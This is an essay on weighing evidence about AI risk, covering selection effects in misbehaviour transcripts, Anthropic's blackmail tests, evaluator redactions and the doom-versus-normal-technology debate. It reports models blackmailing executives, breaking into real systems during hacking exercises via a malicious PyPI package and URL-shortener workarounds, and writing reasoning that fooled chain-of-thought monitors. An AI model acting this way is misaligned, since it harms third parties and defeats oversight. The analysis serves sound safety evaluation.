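Suppose a researcher publishes a transcript in which an AI model blackmails its user, and a reader wants to know whether the model does this in 1 run out of 10 or 1 in 1,000. If this was the first run anybody examined, the transcript favours the higher rate by 100 to 1. But suppose the researcher ran the model 1,000 times, planning to publish one instance if he found any. He would almost certainly find one if the rate is 1 in 10, and would find one with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 0.63, if the rate is 1 in 1,000. The transcript then favours the higher rate by only about 1.6 to 1.

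| Runs searched | Chance of finding an instance if the rate is 1 in 10 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.010 | 65 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.095 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The transcript proves that the model can blackmail somebody, but it doesn't show how often the model does so. If the researcher adds that he found only one case in 1,000 runs, that count is overwhelming evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced about 100 cases.

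Researchers can also search for misbehavior by changing the situation instead of repeating it. A researcher who rewrites a prompt until the model misbehaves can then run the final version many times and publish an accurate failure rate, but only for a prompt chosen because the model fails on it.

### Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that put 16 models from several developers to work in a fictional company. According to *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, an essay posted when the study appeared, the models had access to sensitive information and were either threatened with replacement or assigned goals that conflicted with the company's direction. Models from every developer chose harmful actions at similar rates. They blackmailed executives, leaked confidential documents to competitors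 and, in extreme scenarios, took actions that could have led to someone's death.

In a single Anthropic test scenario, Claude Opus 4 read emails about its coming shutdown and an executive's affair, and it resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios, which suggests that Anthropic wrote many scenarios and nearly all of them produced misconduct. That would be much stronger evidence about ordinary use, because it would cover a variety of situations.

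The rate of blackmail in ordinary use also depends on how often such situations arise:

share of conversations that resemble the scenario × rate of blackmail in those conversations

The study measured only the second factor, how often a model blackmails someone once it is in the scenario. If one conversation in ten million resembled the scenario (an invented figure), a model with a 96% blackmail rate would blackmail someone in about 96 of every billion conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were artificial and gave the models few alternatives to harm, and it knew of no such case in real use.

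This selection weakens comparisons within the study less than it weakens the headline rate. Rates were similar across developers, so Anthropic probably didn't just pick an unusually bad model. Misconduct was most likely when a model faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Anthropic's choice of a fictional company can't easily explain that difference, because the company was in the scenario whether or not the model faced either one.

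It is harder to establish why the models behaved this way. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, and criticise both for relying on anecdotes, lacking adequate controls and attributing human traits to their subjects too readily. A model might blackmail an executive to keep itself running, or because it is continuing a story whose details point towards blackmail. If both explanations predict blackmail in 96% of runs, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, however many runs there are. A control might distinguish them, such as a story that points just as strongly towards blackmail but in which blackmail couldn't save the model.

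Defenders of artificial tests often have a narrower aim, for which one genuine example is enough. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic describes its case studies as a way to find concrete examples of otherwise abstract threats, such as an agent that alters records or hides a code change. Developers can then measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and according to The Jerusalem Post its newer models no longer resort to blackmail in them. The same caution applies to this good news as to the bad, because a developer who knows exactly which scenario a model will face can fix its behaviour there without fixing it elsewhere. If a general fix would certainly pass the old test and a narrow one would pass it 95% of the time, a pass favours the general fix by only 1.05 to 1. A new scenario that the developer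 hadn't seen would distinguish between them much better.

### Incidents found by searching the logs

On September 9, 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during hacking exercises that require a model to retrieve secret data from a simulated network. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

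Anthropic announced three of the four incidents in July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The fourth incident was in that set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

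One of the incidents consisted of four runs, so there were seven runs in all, or about one in 69 million transcripts. That rate is very weak evidence of how Claude behaves when it has a hacking task and an open connection, because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly, including many evaluations with no hacking in them. Fewer than 2% of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to get a second look.

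The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, produced a very different figure for the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 exceeded the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. If the runs are independent, a 95% interval for the rate in this exercise is roughly 11% to 35%.

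AISI drew attention to this exercise because of what it had found, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. If the true rate were 2%, nine or more such runs out of 43 would occur about once in six million exercises, so even the worst of 1,000 exercises would almost never look this bad. Selection could still explain why readers heard about an exercise with a high true rate and not about others with low ones. The 21% is therefore good evidence about Mythos 5 in this exercise but weak evidence about its behaviour on other tasks.

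Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again and no others. The lack of further incidents is also evidence, and its strength depends on how often the search would catch a real one. If we treat finding the known four as a fair test and start with every detection rate equally likely, the expected detection rate after the test is 5/6. Finding nothing more then divides the odds that exactly one further incident exists, rather than none, by six. This probably overstates the evidence, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the wider search. The first pass also looked only for signs of internet access, so the result is almost no evidence about misbehaviour that left no such signs.

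A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gave examples of less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

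To turn these examples into rates, a reader would need to know how many runs gave Claude a similar opportunity. A count of all transcripts would again be too broad, since most runs never involve a paywall or a sensitive form.

Anthropic left out the names of the organisations and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons have little to do with how badly Claude behaved, so the missing names shouldn't make a reader much more suspicious. The omissions make it harder to check Anthropic's judgement that the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact, but Anthropic had notified each agency and briefed the White House, so outsiders could contradict that judgement.

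It's unclear which way to correct for Anthropic's motives, because incidents like these embarrass a company that sells Claude but also support its public argument for pacing the development of frontier AI, which the September report repeats. Readers can infer more if they know how the company decides what to publish. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it will report and when. If it follows such criteria, a period without reports is also evidence.

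### The model's account of its own actions

Anthropic's first explanation of the hacking incidents in July was reassuring. The company described them as closer to operational failures and thought Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was Claude's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, in which Claude regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation.

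Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It had treated the statement "this is a simulation" as proof of what the model had concluded from the evidence. How much weight the statement deserves depends on how likely the model would have been to write it if the evidence had pointed the other way.

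Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and editing the evidence it saw. When the edits made the environment look more real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy working on the task. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. These experiments supply some of the controls that Summerfield and colleagues complained were missing. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

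An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems but stopped its attack as soon as it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The model may therefore have stopped the first time by luck, and the original transcript alone could mislead a reader into trusting it to stop.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The comparison probably favors the newer models, because Anthropic built the test around a failure of Mythos 5. If it had started from an incident involving Opus 5, the order might have been different. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on other tests of biased reasoning and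 recklessness, so the choice of test is less likely to explain the whole gap.

In every harmful run, the newer models first wrote that the environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to the real world. The same statement could come from a model that would stop if it thought the target was real or from one that would make up an excuse to continue.

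### Rates from routine monitoring

Records of routine use don't depend on a specially chosen scenario. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* is a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that automated monitors found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs) and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. They found no deliberate underperformance, overt malice or long-term strategic deception.

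The notes also report tests of the same model for destructive behaviour in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When testers supplied the beginning of the model's output, it behaved destructively 18–25% of the time. This is a different kind of misbehaviour, and the rate is more than a thousand times higher, but we should expect most of that gap when one number comes from routine work and the other from situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. Someone arguing that AI catastrophe is likely or unlikely could quote either number accurately.

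A rate per completion can also look smaller than the rate a user experiences, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions during one task. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, a task with 500 completions would include at least one circumvention about 5% of the time. If a few tasks produced most of the circumventions, the share of affected tasks would be lower.

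Monitoring counts only the misbehaviour that monitors detect. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody would come to harm. The monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on. But they are least likely to detect misbehaviour when the model's reasoning contains a convincing excuse for it, so a low rate of detected misbehaviour is weak evidence that this kind is absent.

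### What a clean report implies

Reassuring documents can be as selective as alarming ones. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument did not cover sycophancy or cheating on coding tests. Because the report openly defends a conclusion, a reader should treat it as an advocate's case and ask what Anthropic could have left out.

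An outside reviewer who sees the full version of a redacted report can check whether the missing passages matter. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 with access to the unredacted version. It assessed the redactions, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them, though readers still couldn't see the missing passages.

Suppose an evaluator would find a serious problem with probability d if one exists, and could tell the public about it with probability v. Ignoring false alarms, a clean report is certain if there is no problem, and if there is one,

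P(clean report | problem) = 1 − d × v

If d is 0.8 and v is 1, a clean report divides the odds of a problem by five. If the company can block half of the findings of a problem, v is 0.5 and a clean report divides the odds by only about 1.7. A clean report gives the same assurance when the evaluator is free to publish everything but has so little access that d is 0.4.

The September incidents show that d can be low even when a company examines its own models. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the exercise's scope.

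Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessment results. This should raise d. As for v, Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

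METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether its models misbehave. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

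The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the basis for these redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, replied that the redactions had removed commercially sensitive information that could help other AI developers move faster. She declined to give the committee the missing material, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A member of the public therefore knows METR's conclusion and reputation, but can't examine much of the argument connecting the evidence to the conclusion.

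OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced narrower agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, 2026. The terms differ between organisations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests, and OpenAI decides whether they get more. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models.

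So v is 0 for internal-only models. Transluce's public report could look the same whether or not it found serious deception in one of them, so a clean report shouldn't change the reader's opinion of those models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can draw conclusions that the public can't.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, negotiated a longer assessment, in which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms reported in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If the company keeps to this rule, redactions will remove favourable and unfavourable evidence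 alike, and readers can worry less about what is missing. But confidential evidence may also be embarrassing, and outsiders will have trouble telling which was the reason for a redaction.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers then know that something is missing, as they would from a blacked-out passage.

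| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Limited by agreed rules, for four months |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | Certain sensitive information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, and staff conversations it won't confirm |
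| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them | Refused requests for access, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | How redactions and refusals affected its conclusions |

In all three agreements, much of the reason to trust a published report comes from the evaluator's right to disclose limits. If a company removes an important finding and the evaluator says that a redaction affected its conclusions, readers know that the report omits something important. As long as the evaluator uses this right, a report without such a warning is nearly as reassuring as one from an evaluator who could publish everything. The exception is a subject that the agreement excludes from the start, such as OpenAI's internal-only models, where the same notice would appear whatever Transluce had found.

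The other two OpenAI agreements also differ in how much readers can infer when no problem is reported. According to Mowshowitz, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and will set its own priorities within that run. This gives OpenAI less room to steer evaluators towards a well-behaved model than if it could choose any run. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. It will also publish some findings, but the absence of a problem from those findings is only weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

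Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers think the programme falls far short of this, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't met the commitment, but he welcomes the assessments because nobody had forced the company to allow them.

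When assessments are voluntary, companies can affect which reports exist. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and participants could leave without public notice. If companies with serious problems are more likely to leave, the fact that a company stayed is slight evidence that it doesn't have one. But the option to leave also makes these four companies a poor sample of the industry, and readers can't tell whether a developer missing from the report withdrew or never took part.

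## Published cases for and against AI catastrophe

Someone writing a book or essay to persuade selects both facts and arguments. Two widely read works from 2025 reach opposite conclusions about AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predict catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a very different forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

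### What each case asks the reader to accept

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and they can't tell by inspecting a trained model what it will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training therefore produces goals nobody intended, that a superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to spare people and could easily defeat them, and that developers would get only one attempt. They want governments to agree on a worldwide halt.

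A reader can check the first step against any good account of how language models work. She can partly check the second, because existing systems do things their developers didn't want, such as attacking real computers during a hacking exercise. But those incidents don't show what goals a far more capable system would have. The remaining steps concern a machine that doesn't exist yet, so she has to judge them by reasoning and analogy.

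Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so in calling AI normal they aren't predicting that it will matter little. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because companies must turn new methods into products, and people and organisations must then learn to use them. They think people will stay in control of AI and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling it, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They recommend policies that make society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal.

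The claim about slow adoption is the easiest of these to check, using the history of earlier technologies and current data on AI use. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they and their opponents disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. They also say that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard. Much of the argument about safety depends on that premise, and a reader without access to the companies' strongest models can test only part of it.

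In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the job market but not their view of the dangers. They explained that their view of the job market rests on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. An attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, so a reader who has checked the employment figures and found them reassuring has learned very little about misuse.

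The same care applies to arguments from people who expect superintelligence soon. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) lists three of their claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. He points out that each claim combines a view about direction with one about speed and scale. Evidence that AI is doing more AI research supports the view about direction, but an advocate can present it as if it also settled the question of speed.

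Advocates also choose how to divide a question into steps. If catastrophe requires five independent conditions and a reader gives each a probability of 0.8, the probability of catastrophe is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. If survival requires five independent conditions and she gives each of those 0.8, the probability of survival is about 0.33 and that of catastrophe about 0.67. Sceptics tend to list conditions for catastrophe, and pessimists conditions for survival. Every step can seem reasonable in both approaches, so a reader has reason to try both before trusting either answer.

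### Evidence that could count against each case

Narayanan and Kapoor said that they were stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and that answering every counterargument would have made their essay several times longer. They described what they saw as the median outcome and gave no probabilities. They would have left out most objections whether or not they had good answers, so readers can infer almost nothing from a missing answer.

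Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good behaviour in weaker systems is little reassurance, because the danger begins when a system becomes able to win against humanity. This position is coherent, but they can't also treat bad behaviour as a strong warning if they would expect it whether or not the book's thesis is true. If weak systems would rarely misbehave even if the thesis is true, their good behaviour is weak evidence against it, like silence from a source that seldom reports anything, and misbehaviour can still be a strong warning. But if weak systems would misbehave with probability 0.9 if the thesis is true and 0.8 if it is false, misbehaviour multiplies the odds of the thesis by only about 1.1, whereas good behaviour would halve them.

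Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of news about capabilities. In their guide, they wrote that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 shouldn't draw people towards their view, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't put people off it. They expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. Treating both kinds of news as irrelevant is consistent, but it leaves readers with fewer ways to find out that the view is wrong. They added that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

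They did make some predictions that can fail, such as that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams with simple software, at forecasting events like elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions resemble the coin flips that Yudkowsky's speaker picked out before tossing. Because the authors made them before knowing the results, a reader who checks every prediction doesn't need to allow for selection.

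Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has changed. In the 2025 guide, they said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and that they had barely discussed the subject because they thought the limits on AI's power were mostly external. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

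Two months later, Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart on the automation of its research. He still doubted that self-improvement would produce superintelligence, and noted that the highest level of automation on the chart remained at 0%. But he wrote that people keep control because AI research still needs them at many points, and that they can lose it if the loop closes fully. He suggested that regulators target such closed loops.

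This concession deserves more weight than another argument for his own side. An advocate for treating AI as normal can always find another historical parallel, but he has little reason to name an exception unless he thinks it is real. The exception also makes the view easier to test, because observers can check whether a company runs its research without people at those points.

The guide does not reply point by point to Scott Alexander, who once found Velikovsky convincing and who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Narayanan and Kapoor thought he had talked past them and that they would talk past him in return. In 2026 another critic published *AI is not normal technology* and only afterwards discovered that it overlapped heavily with Alexander's reply.

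An overlap like this helps a reader estimate how many objections she hasn't heard. If two critics each find eight objections and six are the same, the usual estimate of the total is 8 × 8 / 6, or about 11. They have found ten between them, so about one is missing. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. Critics who read the same blogs will find the same objections even if many others exist, and the estimate will then be too low. This critic thought the counterarguments could fill a book.

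### Who stays to hear the arguments

Advocates often say that the people who have studied their arguments most closely agree with them. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell's 2019 explanation of why this can happen even if the arguments are bad. People who hear a surprising claim listen to a first round of arguments, and those who aren't impressed leave. The others raise objections, hear a second round, and again either leave or stay. The people who reach the later rounds are therefore those who found the earlier ones persuasive.

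Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of four rounds of argument for a false claim. Each round persuades 60% of those who hear it, and only the people it persuades go on to the next. Then 600 people hear the second round, 360 the third and 216 the fourth, which persuades about 130 of them. So 60% of the people who heard all four rounds believe the claim. If all 1,000 had heard all four rounds, and had rejected the claim at the first one that failed to persuade them, only 13% would believe it.

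Now suppose that each round would persuade 80% of its listeners if the claim were true. If a reader picks a random person from those who heard the fourth round and finds that he believes the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. If she picks a random person from the original 1,000 and finds that he ended up believing it, the ratio is 0.8^4/0.6^4, or about 3.2. An advocate who points to the well-informed leaves out the dropouts, and with them much of the evidence.

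Trammell found a long chain of plausible steps more disturbing. If nine people in ten accept each of ten steps, only 35% accept them all. Every sceptic then rejects a step that nearly everyone else accepts. Believers can truthfully say of each sceptic that most people who know the answer to her objection think the objection fails.

Some groups may drive doubters away without meaning to. The commenter 1a3orn, quoted by Noosphere89, compares this to email scams with obviously false stories, which save the scammer time because only gullible people reply. If a movement holds one implausible belief or has a rude leader, sceptics leave early, without refuting its other beliefs.

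One way to test Trammell's explanation is to keep sceptics in the discussion. Researchers did something like this with forecasters who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but the median pair's forecasts still differed by 22.7 percentage points. One of the most useful questions the researchers found was expected to close that gap by only about 1.2 points when its answer is known in 2030. The sceptics hadn't simply missed an argument that would have changed their minds. This doesn't show which side was right, because the same thing could happen if either side had misjudged the arguments.

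Raemon, replying to Noosphere89, says he was slow to accept arguments for AI risk because he could imagine clever people convincing him of something false. Over four years he read the critics and found that many hadn't understood or addressed the main points, which made him more worried. More recently he has found critics who engage with most of the real points, but none has persuaded him that the risk is small.

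Noosphere89 agrees that poor replies are some evidence for the original arguments, but thinks selection keeps that evidence weak. Its strength depends on how hard the critics looked for a sound objection. If a serious search would find one 65% of the time when the risk is small, finding none cuts the odds that the risk is small by about two-thirds. If an afternoon's reading would find one only 10% of the time in that case, finding none cuts those odds by only a tenth.

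### Fifty attempts against five

Some forecasters who reject very high estimates of the risk think that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has worked as hard on arguments that it isn't. They reason that someone who puts the risk below one in a million on first hearing of it is unlikely to spend a career saying so. They compare this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith far outnumber full-time opponents and so seem to have an answer to everything. They also concede that the side with better-developed arguments can be right, as defenders of evolution were against creationists.

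The earlier model of an advocate's search shows how much this could matter. Suppose again that a side that is right has a sound argument with probability 0.5, and that the reader misses the flaw in one of every 20 unsound arguments. Suppose also that people who expect catastrophe have tried 50 unsound arguments and their critics have tried five. The reader hears one argument from each side and can't find a flaw in either.

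The argument for catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of 1.04 in favour of catastrophe, and the argument against has a ratio of 2.7 in the other direction. Together they count against catastrophe by about 2.6 to 1. If the reader started at 0.5, her probability of catastrophe should fall to 0.28. If she had treated the two arguments as cancelling out and settled on 0.8, it should fall to about 0.61.

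The same calculation applies if the two sides are swapped. If critics, companies and their lobbyists had made 50 attempts to show that AI is safe and only five people had looked for dangers, the same two arguments would raise a reader's probability from 0.5 to 0.72. A reader who applies the correction only to the side she already distrusts is using it to support her own side.

People who take the risk seriously have replied to the forecasters that sceptics have searched a good deal, but only for arguments good enough for a newspaper column or a conversation at work. Another reply is that an imbalance in searching matters less now that the debate is old, because it makes a bigger difference when people are looking for the tenth argument than for the thousandth. The model supports the second reply. With 500 attempts on one side and 50 on the other, the two arguments together favour the less-searched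 side by only 1.04 to 1. But the ratio is this close to even because neither argument is now strong evidence, which is hardly a reason to be more confident in either.

A more important objection is that people who search longer also find more sound arguments. Let s be the probability that a side has found a sound argument if its conclusion is true. After N unsound attempts, each of which gets past the reader with probability m, the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is

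1 + s × (1 − m)^N / [1 − (1 − m)^N]

The table compares five attempts with 50 for different values of s. In the second row, each set of five attempts has a 10% chance of finding a sound argument, so 50 attempts have a 65% chance.

| Chance of a sound argument after 5 attempts and after 50 | Reader misses 1 flaw in 20 | Reader misses 1 flaw in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Favours the less-searched side, 2.6 to 1 | Favours the less-searched side, 9.4 to 1 |
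| 0.1 and 0.65 | Favours the less-searched side, 1.3 to 1 | Favours the less-searched side, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01 and 0.9 | Favours the more-searched side, 1.04 to 1 | Favours the more-searched side, 6.2 to 1 |

The advantage of the less-searched side shrinks in the second row and disappears in the third, where sound arguments are so hard to find that five attempts almost never succeed. Sound arguments might be that hard to find in a technical subject that takes years to learn. Even then, a reader who misses one flaw in 20 hardly benefits from the longer search, because a side with 50 unsound arguments can nearly always find one that fools her.

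The result can also reverse if each side shows the reader every argument that passes her check and she knows how many it tried. Suppose each attempt to support a true conclusion produces a sound argument 10% of the time. She then accepts the argument from a given attempt with probability 0.145 if the conclusion is true and 0.05 if it is false. Seven accepted arguments from 50 attempts have a likelihood ratio of about 19, while one from five attempts has a ratio of 1.9, so the evidence favors the side that searched more by about ten to one. But if its 50 attempts had produced only two accepted arguments, the evidence would count against its conclusion by about 19 to 1.

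These figures assume the attempts are independent, so seven versions of one argument shouldn't count as seven attempts. In *Against doom and pause AI*, a sceptic's annotated reading list, segyges recommends an essay by 1a3orn and concludes from it that having many arguments is not a merit in itself. The list includes only items that overlap little and whose refutation would considerably strengthen the case for doom. segyges states this rule, which gives readers some idea of what the list leaves out and why.

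### Whether the imbalance remains

Nobody has counted the published cases on either side, but by 2026 the sceptics had become more numerous and better organised. Narayanan and Kapoor had made AI's medium-term future their main subject and were writing a book about it. The economics writer Noah Smith had published a guest essay by Ramez Naam arguing that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself smarter, wasn't imminent. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reports that nearly every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco centres on that possibility, and he doubts that it is the right discussion to have.

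A ratio of fifty attempts to five therefore looks too lopsided for the present debate as a whole, but it may be about right for particular questions. Sceptics have divided their work among several questions, including whether superintelligence is possible, how fast AI will spread and who gains from alarm, so any single premise in Yudkowsky and Soares's book may have had few determined opponents.

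AI companies have reasons to look for arguments both for and against catastrophe. They need customers and regulators to believe that their products are safe, but frightening claims can also help them. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. When the heads of several companies backed calls to slow down in September 2026, Samrat X and Sharma, in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspected that the executives might be acting in their own interest, but also warned that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. If an executive would give the same warning whether or not he saw a danger, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence that the danger is real or that it is imaginary.

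Campaigners choose arguments partly for their effect on the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) examines which messages about AI might mobilise people. It finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings of extinction have increased interest in regulation, and concludes that this approach won't build the movement its authors want. An argument that campaigners choose for its effect may still be sound, but its popularity is then mainly evidence that it works on audiences.

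A small survey of the American public suggests that an argument's persuasiveness only weakly tracks its quality. The research group AI Impacts reports in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* that people rated all its arguments for AI risk about equally compelling, including a control argument. The arguments that the researchers thought worst did roughly worst at changing people's estimates of the risk, so the public had some ability to tell them apart. The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all, although advocates use it often. In a discussion of the results, AI Impacts also says that adding counterarguments reversed the effect. The person who decides whether readers see a rebuttal and the answer to it can therefore have more influence than the person who wrote the argument.

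### Testimony from inside the companies

Most readers can't check what the strongest unreleased models do, so they depend on people who have worked with them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading cover stories for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

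The article is good evidence that some well-informed people hold these views, but much weaker evidence of how many do. Suppose the two companies have 10,000 employees between them (an invented figure), and a reporter wants to find 25 who think the models are too dangerous to release. If 2% of employees think so, there are 200 of them, and if 40% do, there are 4,000. If one in five of them would talk to her, she could easily find 25 in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If only one in 50 would talk, she could expect about four sources if the figure is 2% and 80 if it is 40%, so finding 25 would practically rule out the lower figure. The number of sources is therefore informative only if few of the people who hold the view would speak to a reporter. Some of Mills's sources also worked outside the companies.

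A survey answered by all staff would directly measure the share who say the models are too dangerous. If only half answered and 40% of them said so, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, because the other half might all disagree or all agree. That range is still narrower than any a reader can get from the article, which gives no share.

The reporter's sources are better than a survey for other questions. Most employees have probably never tried to contain an unreleased model, and one reliable witness can establish what happened in a test. Anthropic itself reports that Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded a monitor that a real attack was harmless, which makes the sources' claim about cover stories easier to believe.

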